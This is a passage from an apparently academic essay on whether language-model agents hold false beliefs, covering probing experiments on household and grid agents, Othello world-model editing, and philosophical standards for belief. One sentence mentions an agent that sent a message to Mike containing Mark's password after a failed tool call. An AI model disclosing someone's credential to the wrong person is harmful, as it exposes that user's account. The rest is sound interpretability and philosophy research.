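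Suppose the model is asked whether there is a knife on the countertop, and there is one. Without the history, the model gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1.5, so *b* is 0.5. With the history, the scores are 1 and 3, so *s* is −2 and *A* is −2.5. Since *b* and *s* are the log odds of "yes" against "no", the probability of "yes" falls from 62 per cent to 12 per cent when only these two answers are considered.

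A negative *A* does not always mean that the model would give the wrong answer. If the scores had favoured "yes" by 3 points without the history and by 0.5 points with it, *A* would again be −2.5, but the model would still answer "yes". The researchers compared the probe's answers with the agents' behaviour in 100 sampled cases. When an agent's next thought implied "no", the probe had also given "no" 96 per cent of the time, and when it implied "yes", the probe had given "yes" 92 per cent of the time. The probe therefore predicts the agent's next thought well, but the probe's answer and the thought both come from the same model reading the same text, so their agreement doesn't show that either one reveals the state that guides the action.

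### Before the action, after it and after the reply

The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent had overlooked an observation. Some agents had learned by imitating successful runs and others by trial and error. In each case, the researchers applied the probe for the overlooked fact at three moments.

Before the agent acted, *A* was close to zero, so the agent had no strong view about the fact. After the agent chose its action, but before it received the reply, *A* was strongly negative, which means the agent confidently expected something false. The reply contained the correct information, and *A* rose a little but stayed below zero. The researchers call this persistence "belief inertia". On their account, the agent forms an expectation about the result of its action and keeps it when the reply contradicts it.

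This sequence would explain some of the errors with failed tool calls, such as the message to Mike that contained Mark's password. The agent may have expected its click to work and kept that expectation after the page showed that the click had failed.

The third measurement is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers selected cases in which the agent's next thought ignored the observation. The probe nearly always agrees with the next thought, so a wrong answer after the reply was almost certain. The false expectation before the reply is more informative, because the agent had not yet received the observation it was going to overlook. The selection affects this result too, since an agent that had expected to see the knife would be very unlikely to overlook it. Estimating how often false expectations persist despite contrary evidence would also require cases in which an agent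 had an equally false expectation and gave it up.

The agents might also have missed the important observation because the context was long. To test this, the researchers cut the history to the two most recent turns, which left the observation easy to find. The agents still ignored it in 95 per cent of cases, so they evidently had more trouble using the observation than finding it.

### Adding the true state

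The researchers then added a description of the household's true state to the end of the context in the same cases. The probe's value became positive, and both kinds of agent completed their tasks much more often. The researchers conclude that the agents could reason well enough to succeed and had failed because of a false belief.

By the correction check, this result is evidence of a false representation, because true information about the household removed the error. But the agents had already received the decisive fact in the observation, and it is unclear why the description of the true state helped when the observation had not. The repetition may have helped, or a plain description may be easier to use than a list of visible objects. The description may also have contained other useful facts, so the improvement could be unrelated to the observation the agents had overlooked.

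A more basic difficulty is that the added text may have changed the action directly. A sentence that mentions a knife on the countertop makes the command "take knife from countertop" a more likely continuation, and "yes" a more likely answer to a question about the knife. The text could have improved both the action and the probe's value without either affecting the other. To show that the action depends on what the agent takes to be true, an experimenter would have to change the agent's internal state without changing the text.

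A comparison message, such as an equally long description of the bathroom, could at least narrow down the possibilities. The researchers could also have falsely told the agent that the knife was in a particular drawer. If the agent then went to that drawer, listed the knife among the things it had found and stopped searching elsewhere, a false representation would explain all three actions better than the mere presence of the word "knife" in the message.

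One may also object that asking a question can create the answer. During an ordinary run, nobody asks the agent whether there is a knife on the countertop, and it may have no state that represents the matter either way. The question could make the model work out an answer on the spot. This is certainly possible, but it is a less serious problem when the answer is false. A direct question about the knife gives the model a good opportunity to use the observation that mentions it, and in these cases the model still leaned the wrong way. (It had to answer with its first word, though, and might have done better if it could have reasoned first.)

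### Comparing the expectation with the reply

To remedy this, the researchers made agents write down what they had expected, whether the reply confirmed it, and what they now took the situation to be. They call this comparison of expectation and reply a "surprise signal", though it need not involve the concept of error, which Davidson thought surprise requires.

When the researchers applied this method to cases where the agent had overlooked an observation, the probe's value started below zero. It became positive when the agent compared its expectation with the reply, and rose most when the agent wrote down its new view of the situation. That last rise is weak evidence of an internal change, because an agent that has just written "there is a knife on the coffee table" can answer the question by repeating that sentence.

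The method also improved results on whole tasks. For a model with 3 billion parameters that had learned by trial and error, success on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 70.8 to 79.1 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2, which received only new instructions and no training, improved from 47.6 to 49.8 per cent. Instructing DeepSeek to reflect several times used more text and gave 46.3 per cent, so extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. However, this test had only 134 tasks, so the difference between 46.3 and 49.8 per cent is about five tasks.

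It is also uncertain whether the agents recorded what they really expected. Under the instructions for the household tasks, the agent states what it expected to see and what it saw at the same time. The environment's reply is already in its context by then, so the agent could adjust the stated expectation to fit.

### A grid with nothing out of date

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler environment in which old information could not mislead the agent. Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a 9-by-9 grid, where it had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Before every move, it received a complete, current map of the grid and was told whether it had the key, but it received no record of earlier moves. It then reasoned in writing and chose to go left, right, up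 or down.

The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. To estimate where the agent took itself to be, they trained small classifiers on the model's activations. One classifier estimated the agent's position, another whether it had the key and a third whether the door was open. Each gave probabilities, which the researchers multiplied together to obtain a probability for every combination of position, key and door:

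q(position, key, door) ∝ q(position) × q(key) × q(door).

They then scaled the results to add up to one over the 142 combinations that can occur in the game. This estimate has the same form as *b* in the agent loop, but they computed it from outside the agent.

The classifiers made one estimate from the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and another from those at the end of the reasoning. They were tested on game states that had not occurred in training. Before reasoning, the classifiers were always right about the key and the door. The position they rated most probable was exactly right in 34.8 per cent of cases and at most one step off in 95.5 per cent. A random guess among the 39 open cells would be exactly right in 2.6 per cent.

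After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the estimates fell to about 89 per cent for the key and the door, and to 13.1 per cent for the exact position. The model may still have been as certain of its position as before. The last few words of its reasoning are probably about its next move, and the position may be easier to decode elsewhere. The estimates also depend on the quality of the classifiers.

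### Two kinds of regret

An agent can choose badly because it doesn't know where it is, or because it acts against what it knows. Okcu and colleagues separated these two causes with a calculation that also needs a value for each situation the agent can reach. They inferred these values from the agent's choices. If the agent usually moved towards one cell and away from another, they gave the first the higher value.

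Let *V(s, a)* be the value of the situation that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and let *c* be the action it chose. Two quantities then describe what the choice cost:

R = maxₐ Σₛ q(s) V(s, a) − Σₛ q(s) V(s, c)

I = Σₛ q(s) maxₐ V(s, a) − maxₐ Σₛ q(s) V(s, a).

*R*, called the belief–action gap, is the loss from not taking the best action given the estimate. *I* is what the agent would gain if it learned the true state before choosing. Their sum is the expected regret, the average loss compared with an agent that always knows where it is.

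Suppose the estimate gives a probability of 0.7 that the agent is in cell A and 0.3 that it is in cell B, and only two actions are worth considering.

| Where the agent may be | Probability | Value of going up | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 0.7 | 10 | 4 |
| Cell B | 0.3 | 0 | 8 |
| Average over both | – | 7 | 5.2 |

Going up is the better choice, with an average value of 7. Going right averages 5.2, so an agent that goes right gives up 7 − 5.2 = 1.8, which is *R*. An agent that knew its position would go up in cell A and right in cell B, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. *I* is the difference between this and the best average without that knowledge, 9.4 − 7 = 2.4, so the expected regret of going right is 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2. *R* is still 1.8 even if the agent is in cell B, where going right is the best move, because *R* measures whether the action fits the estimate,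 not whether it succeeds.

The table shows the averages over all 3,194 decisions. For the first column, the researchers made the model choose a move without reasoning first.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *R* (acting against the estimate) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| *I* (value of knowing the state) | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with the estimate, even though the estimate had become less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the greater consistency did not come from the agent working out its position more exactly.

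The values behind these numbers are uncertain. The researchers inferred one set for the choices made without reasoning and another for those made after it, so the two columns may not use the same scale. The share of the regret that comes from *R* avoids this problem, because a change of scale affects *R* and *I* equally. It fell from

0.467 / 0.681 ≈ 69 per cent to 0.268 / 0.582 ≈ 46 per cent,

so the conclusion doesn't depend on the scale. The rise in *I*, by contrast, may partly reflect the classifiers' greater difficulty in reading the position after reasoning.

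A bigger problem is that the inferred values predict the agent's choices rather poorly. In states set aside for testing, they predicted its move correctly 29.2 per cent of the time before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it. A random guess among four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. If the researchers misjudge an agent's values, it will seem to act against its own estimate even when it doesn't. The model also chose its moves somewhat randomly, which produces some regret by itself. A large *R* is therefore a reason to look more closely at a decision, but it does not prove that the agent ignored what it knew.

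A comparison in a separate four-room environment gives some support to the idea that agents ignore useful information. The researchers trained one model to predict the agent's moves from its activations, and another of the same kind to predict the best moves from the same activations. Accuracy was 45.4 per cent for the agent's moves and 96.0 per cent for the best moves. The activations contained enough information to find the best move, although the agent often made a different one. However, the trained model may have done some of the computation needed to turn that information into a move.

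### Walking into a wall

The clearest examples of an agent acting against correct information are three decisions to walk into a wall. Okcu and colleagues gave the model the same map again, with varying amounts of its original reasoning but without its final choice, and asked about the neighbouring cells. In all three cases, it correctly answered that the direction it had chosen was blocked.

The model gave the right answer about the wall, so a false picture of the grid would not explain these collisions if the model had the same information when it chose its move. It is like Yetman's driver, who has an accurate map but holds it the wrong way round. The household agent's error is different. It needed a knife, and looking elsewhere was reasonable if it took the countertop to be empty, so correcting its picture should help it.

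Three cases show that such errors may happen, but not how often. The objection that a question can create its own answer is also stronger here than for the household agents, because the map was in the context and a question about the cell to the left prompts the model to look at that cell. Okcu and colleagues warn that their questions may have elicited information that the model did not use when it decided, so they left the answers out of the calculation of *R*. The agent may have chosen its move without representing the wall at all. But its move into the wall did not result from representing the cell as open, unless the question itself corrected that mistake.

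The researchers also cut the agent's reasoning off at many points, made the model choose a move at each one and compared successive choices. In 46 decisions, they asked it six questions at each point as well, about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of the six answers was correct. In 161 cases the agent switched from a good move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six answers were correct both before and after.

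These switches do not seem to result from new mistakes about the agent's immediate surroundings, but they could result from a mistake about something further away. For example, an agent may know that the cell to its left is open but wrongly believe that the corridor beyond it leads to the key, and none of the six questions would reveal this. The answers still made it somewhat easier to predict when the agent was about to abandon a good move.

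### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues also tested what changes the agent's choice. They combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move. The model then gave the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, and the move from the decision that supplied the map less than 0.17.

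The borrowed reasoning may have given the model a false picture of its position, even though the same context contained the correct map. Or it may have led the model to its move without giving it any such picture. One could test this by asking the model where it was and what was next to it. If it described the position from the borrowed reasoning, the same false picture would explain both its move and its answers.

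Another test shows that text can change a model's move without supplying any facts. At various points in the reasoning, the researchers added a sentence in which the model seemed to recheck the grid and conclude that a different move was correct. The sentence did not mention a wall, a key or a position. The model switched to the suggested move every time if it had given its original move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases if that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

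This makes the first objection to the household experiment more serious. If a sentence without facts can redirect an agent, a change in behaviour after text is added does not by itself show that the text corrected a false picture. The description of the household did at least contain facts and did not tell the agent what to do.

Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited those at about the last twelve tokens (words or parts of words) of the reasoning, where they could decode fairly well how firmly the model had decided. When they added a pattern associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as with a random pattern of the same size. When they replaced all the activations in this stretch with those from another decision, the model switched to the move from that decision in 20.8 per cent of cases.

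So a researcher may be able to read information from a model's activations and still not be able to control the model by editing them. The model might use another copy of the information, or use it in a form that the edit did not reproduce. Okcu and colleagues point out that their results cover only the edits they tried. Those edits targeted the choice of a move, not the position, the key or the door, so whether the agent uses the state estimate that the classifiers decoded remains untested.

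### Editing a board inside a model

Unlike the two agent experiments, an earlier line of research made a model's internal picture false and observed what the model did. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on records of Othello, a game played on an 8-by-8 board. Players take turns placing a disc, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour. The model learned to predict a legal next move from only the names of the squares played, such as "E3", without being shown a board or told the rules.

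After the researchers trained the model on 20 million random games, its first choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. It had not simply memorised the games, since another model made illegal choices 0.02 per cent of the time even though its training left out every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's activations. At the best layer it misclassified 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with about 26 per cent for a probe of an untrained model. This showed that the model carried the information. To test whether the model also used this information, as Harding's second criterion requires, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified a single square differently, for example the disc on E6 as black instead of white. They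 kept the list of moves the same.

The changed disc altered which moves were legal. If the model used its internal board, its predictions should now follow the false board. The researchers counted as errors the legal moves on the false board that the model missed and the illegal ones it included. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. They repeated this with 1,000 boards that can never arise in a real game, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

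The model received no new text that could have suggested these moves. The edit was designed only to change the probe's reading of one square, but the model's moves changed as the rules of the game require. This is hard to explain unless the model used the edited state as a representation of the board. The error passes the dependence check under a change inside the model, whereas the household experiment changed only the text.

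The model sometimes corrected the false board. In one example, the researchers changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer, but at the next layer the probe again read the true colour. Later layers could apparently restore it from the record of the moves, which was still available to the model. The researchers had to repeat the edit at each following layer to make the false colour persist.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to make the same edit. Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe because a simple one could not read the colours reliably. Nanda and colleagues trained a simple probe to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, and it was right about more than 99 per cent of the squares. The model seems to represent discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than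 as black and white. The researchers could switch a disc between the two by adding a fixed pattern to the activations. The model's moves then had an average of only 0.10 errors when compared with the moves allowed on the false board. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers looked for the wrong content.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the Othello research as a compelling example of a language model that maintains an up-to-date internal picture of a changing situation. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the usual account is that the model first updates its internal picture of the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves.

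This order does not always hold. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the board late in the game still changed the moves, which suggests that the model used both methods. An agent in a grid might likewise represent a wall correctly but choose its move by a method that doesn't take the wall into account.

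### What later work found

The internal board is less complete than the first results suggested, and how complete it is depends on the games used for training. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested two of the original Othello models. Different openings can lead to the same position, and a model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after each of them. The model trained on random games mostly did. The model trained on championship games treated most such pairs of openings differently, although the usual tests had shown little difference between the two models. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the random-game model continued to play almost perfectly, while the championship model failed at once.

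Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness in models they had trained on taxi directions in Manhattan. One model produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time. When they replaced a tenth of its turns with the permitted turns to which it assigned the lowest probability, only 6 per cent of its routes were valid.

However, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different kinds on Othello. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. They consider this considerably stronger evidence that models represent the board internally than earlier studies provided.

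*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested models that already predicted Othello moves well on new tasks that depended on the board. The models made little use of their internal board. A model trained to write out the whole board often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares, but the legal moves on that board were frequently the same as on the true one. The model had therefore recovered just enough of the board to predict the next move.

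This result makes it uncertain which of the model's errors are misrepresentations. A disc of the wrong colour is an error if the model's internal state stands for the exact position of every disc, but not if it stands for any board that allows the same next moves. Similarly, the viewer at the window made no error if his state meant "horse or cow on a dark night". The experiments of 2022 and 2023 cannot fully settle this, because they tested each false board by the next moves it allowed. A harder test would be to change a disc that does not affect the next move and see whether the model's predictions go wrong several moves later, when that disc begins to matter.

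## Whether the errors concern the world or the text, and whether they amount to belief

An agent has a note in its context that a price file is in folder A, but someone has since moved the file to folder B. When the user asks for a price, the agent looks in folder A. If the state that led it there had the content "the file is in folder A", the agent misrepresented the file's location. But the content could also have been "the note lists the file in folder A". That is true, so on this reading the agent got nothing wrong, and its note was just out of date.

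The choice resembles the one between "horse" and "horse or cow on a dark night", and information again favours the reading without an error. Suppose that in 200 sessions the record lists folder A half the time and folder B the other half, and that in a tenth of each group the file is really in the other folder. If the agent's state always follows the record, it carries 1 bit of information about the record but only 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the file's location. Other numbers can't reverse this. During a session, the model learns about the file only through text, so

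I(state, location) ≤ I(state, text).

Attributing "the file is in folder A" to the agent would explain why it opens that folder when it needs the file. "The record lists folder A" doesn't explain this by itself, just as a librarian who learns that an old catalogue lists a book on the third floor will go there only if she takes the catalogue to be right. Either the agent also takes the record to be accurate, which is a false claim about the world, or it follows a rule that leads from a line of text to a command without representing the file's location. Anyone who denies the error therefore has to assume such a rule.

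In the experiment with outdated instruction files, some agents also went to an old folder that no file listed any longer, so their states can't have been about a record. (Their guesses and the outdated line may have produced different states that led to the same command. A probe trained on one group of runs and applied to the other could show whether they did.)

### Letting the agent look

An experimenter can test the two readings by keeping the record the same and changing only the world. The agent starts each run with the same note saying that a file is in folder A. In half of the runs the file is there, and in the other half someone has moved it to folder B. Until the agent looks, the model has received the same text in both groups, so its behaviour can't support either reading. The agent then lists the contents of folder A. If the file has moved, the list doesn't include it, but the note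 remains in the context. The experimenter then asks which folder the note gives and where the file is, and lets the agent continue.

If the agent's state was about the record, the missing file is no evidence against it, because the record still lists folder A. If the state was about the file, the agent should give up that state, search other folders, and answer that the record lists folder A but the file isn't there. Agents with outdated instruction files behaved roughly like this. Most of those that used an old path then searched the project for the current one, although nobody asked them the two questions.

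A defender of the text reading could reply that the state was about the most recent text on the file's location. The list is more recent than the note, so it would change that state too. To rule this out, the experimenter could add a message after the list that repeats the line about folder A. In some runs the message comes from a colleague who has just put the file back, and in others it is a page from last year's log. An agent that goes by the most recent text should return to folder A in both cases, but one that tracks the file should do so only after the colleague's message. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of web pages, the models' choice of page followed the dates. This is some evidence for the second pattern, because a page's date affects whether its statements are still true but not their content.

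Each amendment to the text reading, such as a further change to "the most recent text from a reliable source", adds a condition that matters only for finding the file. A state that represents what a perfectly reliable and current record would list is hardly different from one that represents where the file is.

The test also requires a model to distinguish a fact from somebody's opinion about it, and some evidence suggests that models can. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on the activations of Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between words, as the model processed stories in which a character had a true or false belief. Probes on some heads could predict what the character believed, or what was true in the story, with more than 75 per cent accuracy. An agent might likewise represent both the location a note gives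 for the file and the file's actual location.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studied a similar distinction with artificial sequences. A hidden process moves between states and produces symbols, which a language model receives as text. Suppose that the process is about to produce "a, b" in one hidden state and "a, c" in another. A model that kept only its prediction of the next symbol would not distinguish these states, since "a" comes next in both. Across 40 such processes, simple probes recovered more about the hidden state than next-symbol predictions could explain, and this surplus varied between processes as theory predicted. For one process, Mess3, what can be inferred about the hidden state is so closely related to the next-symbol prediction that no such probe could show which of them the model represents.

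The models therefore represent more than the next symbol, but this doesn't show that they represent the world. The hidden states in Mess3 differ only in the symbols they will produce later, so one could describe the same activations as an estimate of future text. More generally, if two contents always occur together, more accurate decoding won't show which one the model represents. The experimenter has to create a situation in which they differ, for instance by moving a file.

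### Learning about the world through text

The list without the file is also text, so one may object that the agent has only compared one piece of text with another, and that its errors can't concern anything beyond text. The usual reply is that animals, too, learn about the world only through signals, yet can represent more than those signals. An ant finds its way home using its own strides and light from the sky, and a person who sees a chair represents the chair, even though seeing it depends on a pattern of firing in the retina.

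Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make a similar point about causes. Cats cause people to write about them, and these texts cause activations in a model, so a causal chain connects the activations to cats. They also cite Dennis Stampe's example of a barometer, which represents a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause the reading. A fall in air pressure causes both. When an agent lists a folder, the chain is much shorter than the one from cats to a model's training, because the computer produces the list from what is on the disk at that moment.

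Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised a thought experiment against the idea that text alone can connect a system to the world. An octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages without seeing the islands. One islander then describes a catapult she has invented. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not understand what a catapult is. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether it could represent one. An agent with tools is in a better position than the octopus because it can use them to check its environment.

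The comparison with animals defeats the objection by showing that a state can be about a file even though the evidence arrived as text, but it doesn't show that any particular state is. Unlike an ant's strides, text can also quote earlier text. The line "the file is in folder A" may be a fresh report from the disk, a quotation from an old log or a guess that the model wrote ten steps earlier, and the words are the same each time. If an agent treated all three alike, the comparison with the ant would give little reason to think that the agent represents the folder.

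### Where the standard of correctness comes from

Calling the search in folder A an error requires a standard that the search failed to meet. A language model's training and use provide several standards, and the search meets some but not others.

In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict how existing texts continue. The penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that in one text, a person reads in a note that a file is in folder A and opens that folder, but the file is in folder B. When predicting which folder the person opens, a model that gives "A" a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.11. If it instead gives "B" a probability of 0.9 because the file is there, leaving 0.1 for "A", its penalty is 2.30. By this standard, predicting "A" is correct even though the file is in folder B.

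Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, warn against inferring how a system works from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but we track the truth about many things because doing so helped. A model may likewise track the world as a means of predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein use this idea to answer the objection that training on text can't give a model's states the function of representing the world. They argue that training keeps the weights that reduce error, much as natural selection keeps useful traits, so a state that helps predict a physics textbook by tracking physics could have the function of tracking physics. They concede that mutations are random while training changes weights in a chosen direction, but they don't think this difference matters.

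The argument shows that world-directed functions are possible, but tracking records and tracking files can both be means of predicting text. To find out which one training favoured, we need cases where they led to different results, as with Dretske's bacterium. Later training, in which developers reward agents for completing tasks, could provide such cases. If no files moved during those tasks, a state that tracked the record would have earned the same reward as one that tracked the file, and the training history doesn't determine the content. If some files did move, agents that stopped relying on the record after a failed search would have done better. The state behind the search would then have the function of tracking the file, and the search in folder A would be an error.

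Judging by the user's purpose gives yet another result. A search in folder A does not help a user who needs the prices, but "folder A" is the right answer for a user who is checking the documentation and wants to know which folder the note lists for the file. People assign this purpose, as they do a thermometer's, and it can change without any change in the model. It can therefore determine whether an answer is good, but not what an internal state represents.

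Training on task success seems the most relevant standard for an agent, because it concerns what the agent does with its states. It is also the hardest for outsiders to apply, since they usually don't know whether the training tasks included files that moved.

### Old maps and old copies

Suppose a search service returns yesterday's copy of a web page as if it were new, and the agent gives the user yesterday's price as today's. The agent is in the same position as a hiker who reasons well from an old map and ends up with a false belief about a bridge. If a shop sold her the map as a new edition, the shop is at fault, but she still has a false belief.

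An agent that accepts an outdated price because its software presented an old copy as new has reasoned correctly from what it received. If the model represents the price at all, it misrepresents it, but the fault lies in the software. If the software had labelled the copy "retrieved yesterday", the model would have been at fault for ignoring the label. Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs* connects belief with what a system ought to believe, given its purposes, information and capabilities. By that standard, an agent with no sign that the copy is old ought to accept the price, so its error would count in favour of its having beliefs.

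Whether the agent as a whole has the false belief depends on the definition of belief. *Scattered thoughts on what it means for an LLM to believe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several, including that a system believes a claim if it contains an explicit representation that the claim is true, or if it behaves as a believer would. Applying the first definition involves examining the model's activations. The second applies more naturally to the model and harness together, because the model alone can't look up a page or edit a file. The post also argues that containing information is not enough for belief, since the Eiffel Tower contains the information that it is in Paris but obviously doesn't believe it.

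The model can also make an error that the whole system does not. If the model bases an edit on an old reading of a file and the harness rejects the edit, the model had a false picture of the file, but the system left the file intact. Similarly, a ship can avoid a rock that is missing from the navigator's chart if a lookout sees it. It would be misleading to say simply that the ship believed the water was clear, or that it didn't.

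The dependence check shows which part needs repair. If the error remains after the experimenter replaces the old text with current text, a better harness won't fix it.

### States that guide behaviour without being beliefs

A state that misrepresents the file may still not be a belief. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich described states that help produce beliefs or behaviour but are cut off from a person's general reasoning. He called them subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief, and his examples included the states that underlie our grasp of grammar. Suppose a speaker has a state that represents a grammatical rule and helps her recognise well-formed sentences. She also believes that if the rule holds, Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken about language. She doesn't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because she can't use the state in this inference. If she read about the rule in a textbook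 and believed it, she could draw the conclusion. Stich added that people can usually report their beliefs when asked, but not states of this kind.

The Othello model's internal board may be a state used for little beyond one task. It guided the model's moves, but models of this kind made little use of their internal boards in new tasks. An ant's home vector may be another such state, since it seems to serve only the ant's walks.

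One could apply Stich's point to the moved file by giving the agent a new premise, such as that the nightly backup covers only folder A. An agent that believes the file is in folder A should conclude that the backup includes it, and might tell a worried user not to make another copy. A habit of opening folder A wouldn't lead to that conclusion or that advice. This extends the spread check from the actions an agent usually takes to conclusions nobody could have planned for.

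But the result would be hard to interpret when the false content is also written in the context, because the model could combine the two sentences about folder A as a logic exercise without taking either to be true. The experimenter should therefore compare these runs with runs in which the note comes from a source the agent has reason to distrust. In those runs, the agent should still be able to work out what would follow if the note were right, but it should no longer advise the user against making a copy.

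### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a state in a model that marks sentences as true or false and affects what the model writes. They propose four standards for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model marks mostly true sentences as true, on subjects where it should know the answer | It marks "Paris is in France" as true |
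| Coherence | The marks fit together logically and survive rephrasing | It doesn't also mark "Paris is not in France" as true |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the marks works across subjects | A probe trained on cities also works for numbers |
| Use | The marks help determine the output in the way beliefs would | Switching a mark makes the model's advice worse |

No standard is enough by itself. In earlier work, the two philosophers examined a probe that seemed to show whether a model took a sentence to be true. The probe was right more than 80 per cent of the time on test sentences that didn't contain the word "not". When they added sentences that did, its accuracy on one set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probe had evidently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original test.

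Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy. Changing their activations along directions found by probes reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence that they meet the use standard. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein had found weak evidence against uniformity in earlier research. These results make it more plausible that models have belief-like states, but they don't show that an agent has one about the location of a particular file it is working with.

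Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to explain why models succeed, and only mostly true beliefs can do that. This creates a difficulty for any argument from error, because the errors that suggest a false representation are, taken alone, evidence against the accuracy this explanation requires. They acknowledge that a system can have false beliefs, but propose to look for them only after finding a reliable way to detect true ones. They also consider Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible and find it redundant, since a model that can mark sentences as true can always mark one incorrectly.

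Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate. Because people control a model's training and prompts, they could trick it into terrible beliefs, as Descartes imagined a demon doing to him, and its inferences might still be sound. David Lewis similarly held that we should ascribe to others the errors we would have made with their evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the reasonableness requirement mainly for practical reasons. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after training on much of the internet, and reasonable but false beliefs don't explain success.

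The first of these reasons hardly applies to an old record, because the experimenter knows exactly what the agent has received. Imagine a probe that matches the record in 95 per cent of cases, whether or not the record is current. If one record in a hundred is out of date and there are only two possible answers, its overall accuracy is

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.94.

The representation would easily meet the accuracy standard, yet it would be wrong in 95 per cent of the cases with an old record. So a representation can be accurate overall and still be predictably wrong in a few cases.

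These numbers don't solve the original problem, because a probe that detected only what the record lists would produce them too. The test should therefore include contexts in which the record is plainly wrong, such as a note that a file is in folder A, followed by a listing of that folder that doesn't contain it. A probe for what the model takes to be true should change its answer there, while a probe for the content of the note should not. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change within a conversation, so their standards don't yet cover this case.

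In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object more generally that methods which match internal states with beliefs and desires are too fragile, and argue that researchers should ground claims about beliefs and desires in behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein turned to models' internals in 2024 partly because models' behaviour was so limited. They wrote that models did no long-term planning and had no robust way of changing the world. Agents that edit files for hours now offer much more behaviour to study.

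### Shanahan on going to look

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, wrote in "Talking About Large Language Models" that a bare model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein cite this as an example of mistakenly inferring how a system works from what it is trained to do. If Shanahan meant that predicting text rules out belief, their criticism is right, because a system could form beliefs in order to predict text.

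But Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies that he meant this. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he asks when the word "belief" is appropriate, not what models ultimately are. We ordinarily use the word for people and animals that act, find something out and then change what they do and say. Someone who wonders whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look. A simple chatbot can't, and a bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Shanahan thinks the word needs fewer qualifications as developers add images, then actions such as retrieving web pages or running code, and finally a real or virtual body.

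An agent that finds folder A empty and searches elsewhere fits Shanahan's description quite well, since it has done something close to looking into the pot. The clarified view has a different weakness. It makes belief a question of how well the word fits, so it can't distinguish agents that behave alike for different reasons. One agent may search elsewhere because it no longer takes the file to be in folder A, and another because it always tries the next folder after a failure. Shanahan could reply that they would behave differently in enough other situations. That would make belief depend on a wide pattern of behaviour, which brings his view close to Schwitzgebel's.

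*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more open to describing language models in terms of beliefs. It answers arguments meant to debunk the idea that language models have minds, and it recommends more caution about attributing consciousness to them than about attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires. On such a view, an agent could falsely believe that a folder contains a file, whether or not the agent is conscious.

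### Goldstein and Levinstein on representation and action

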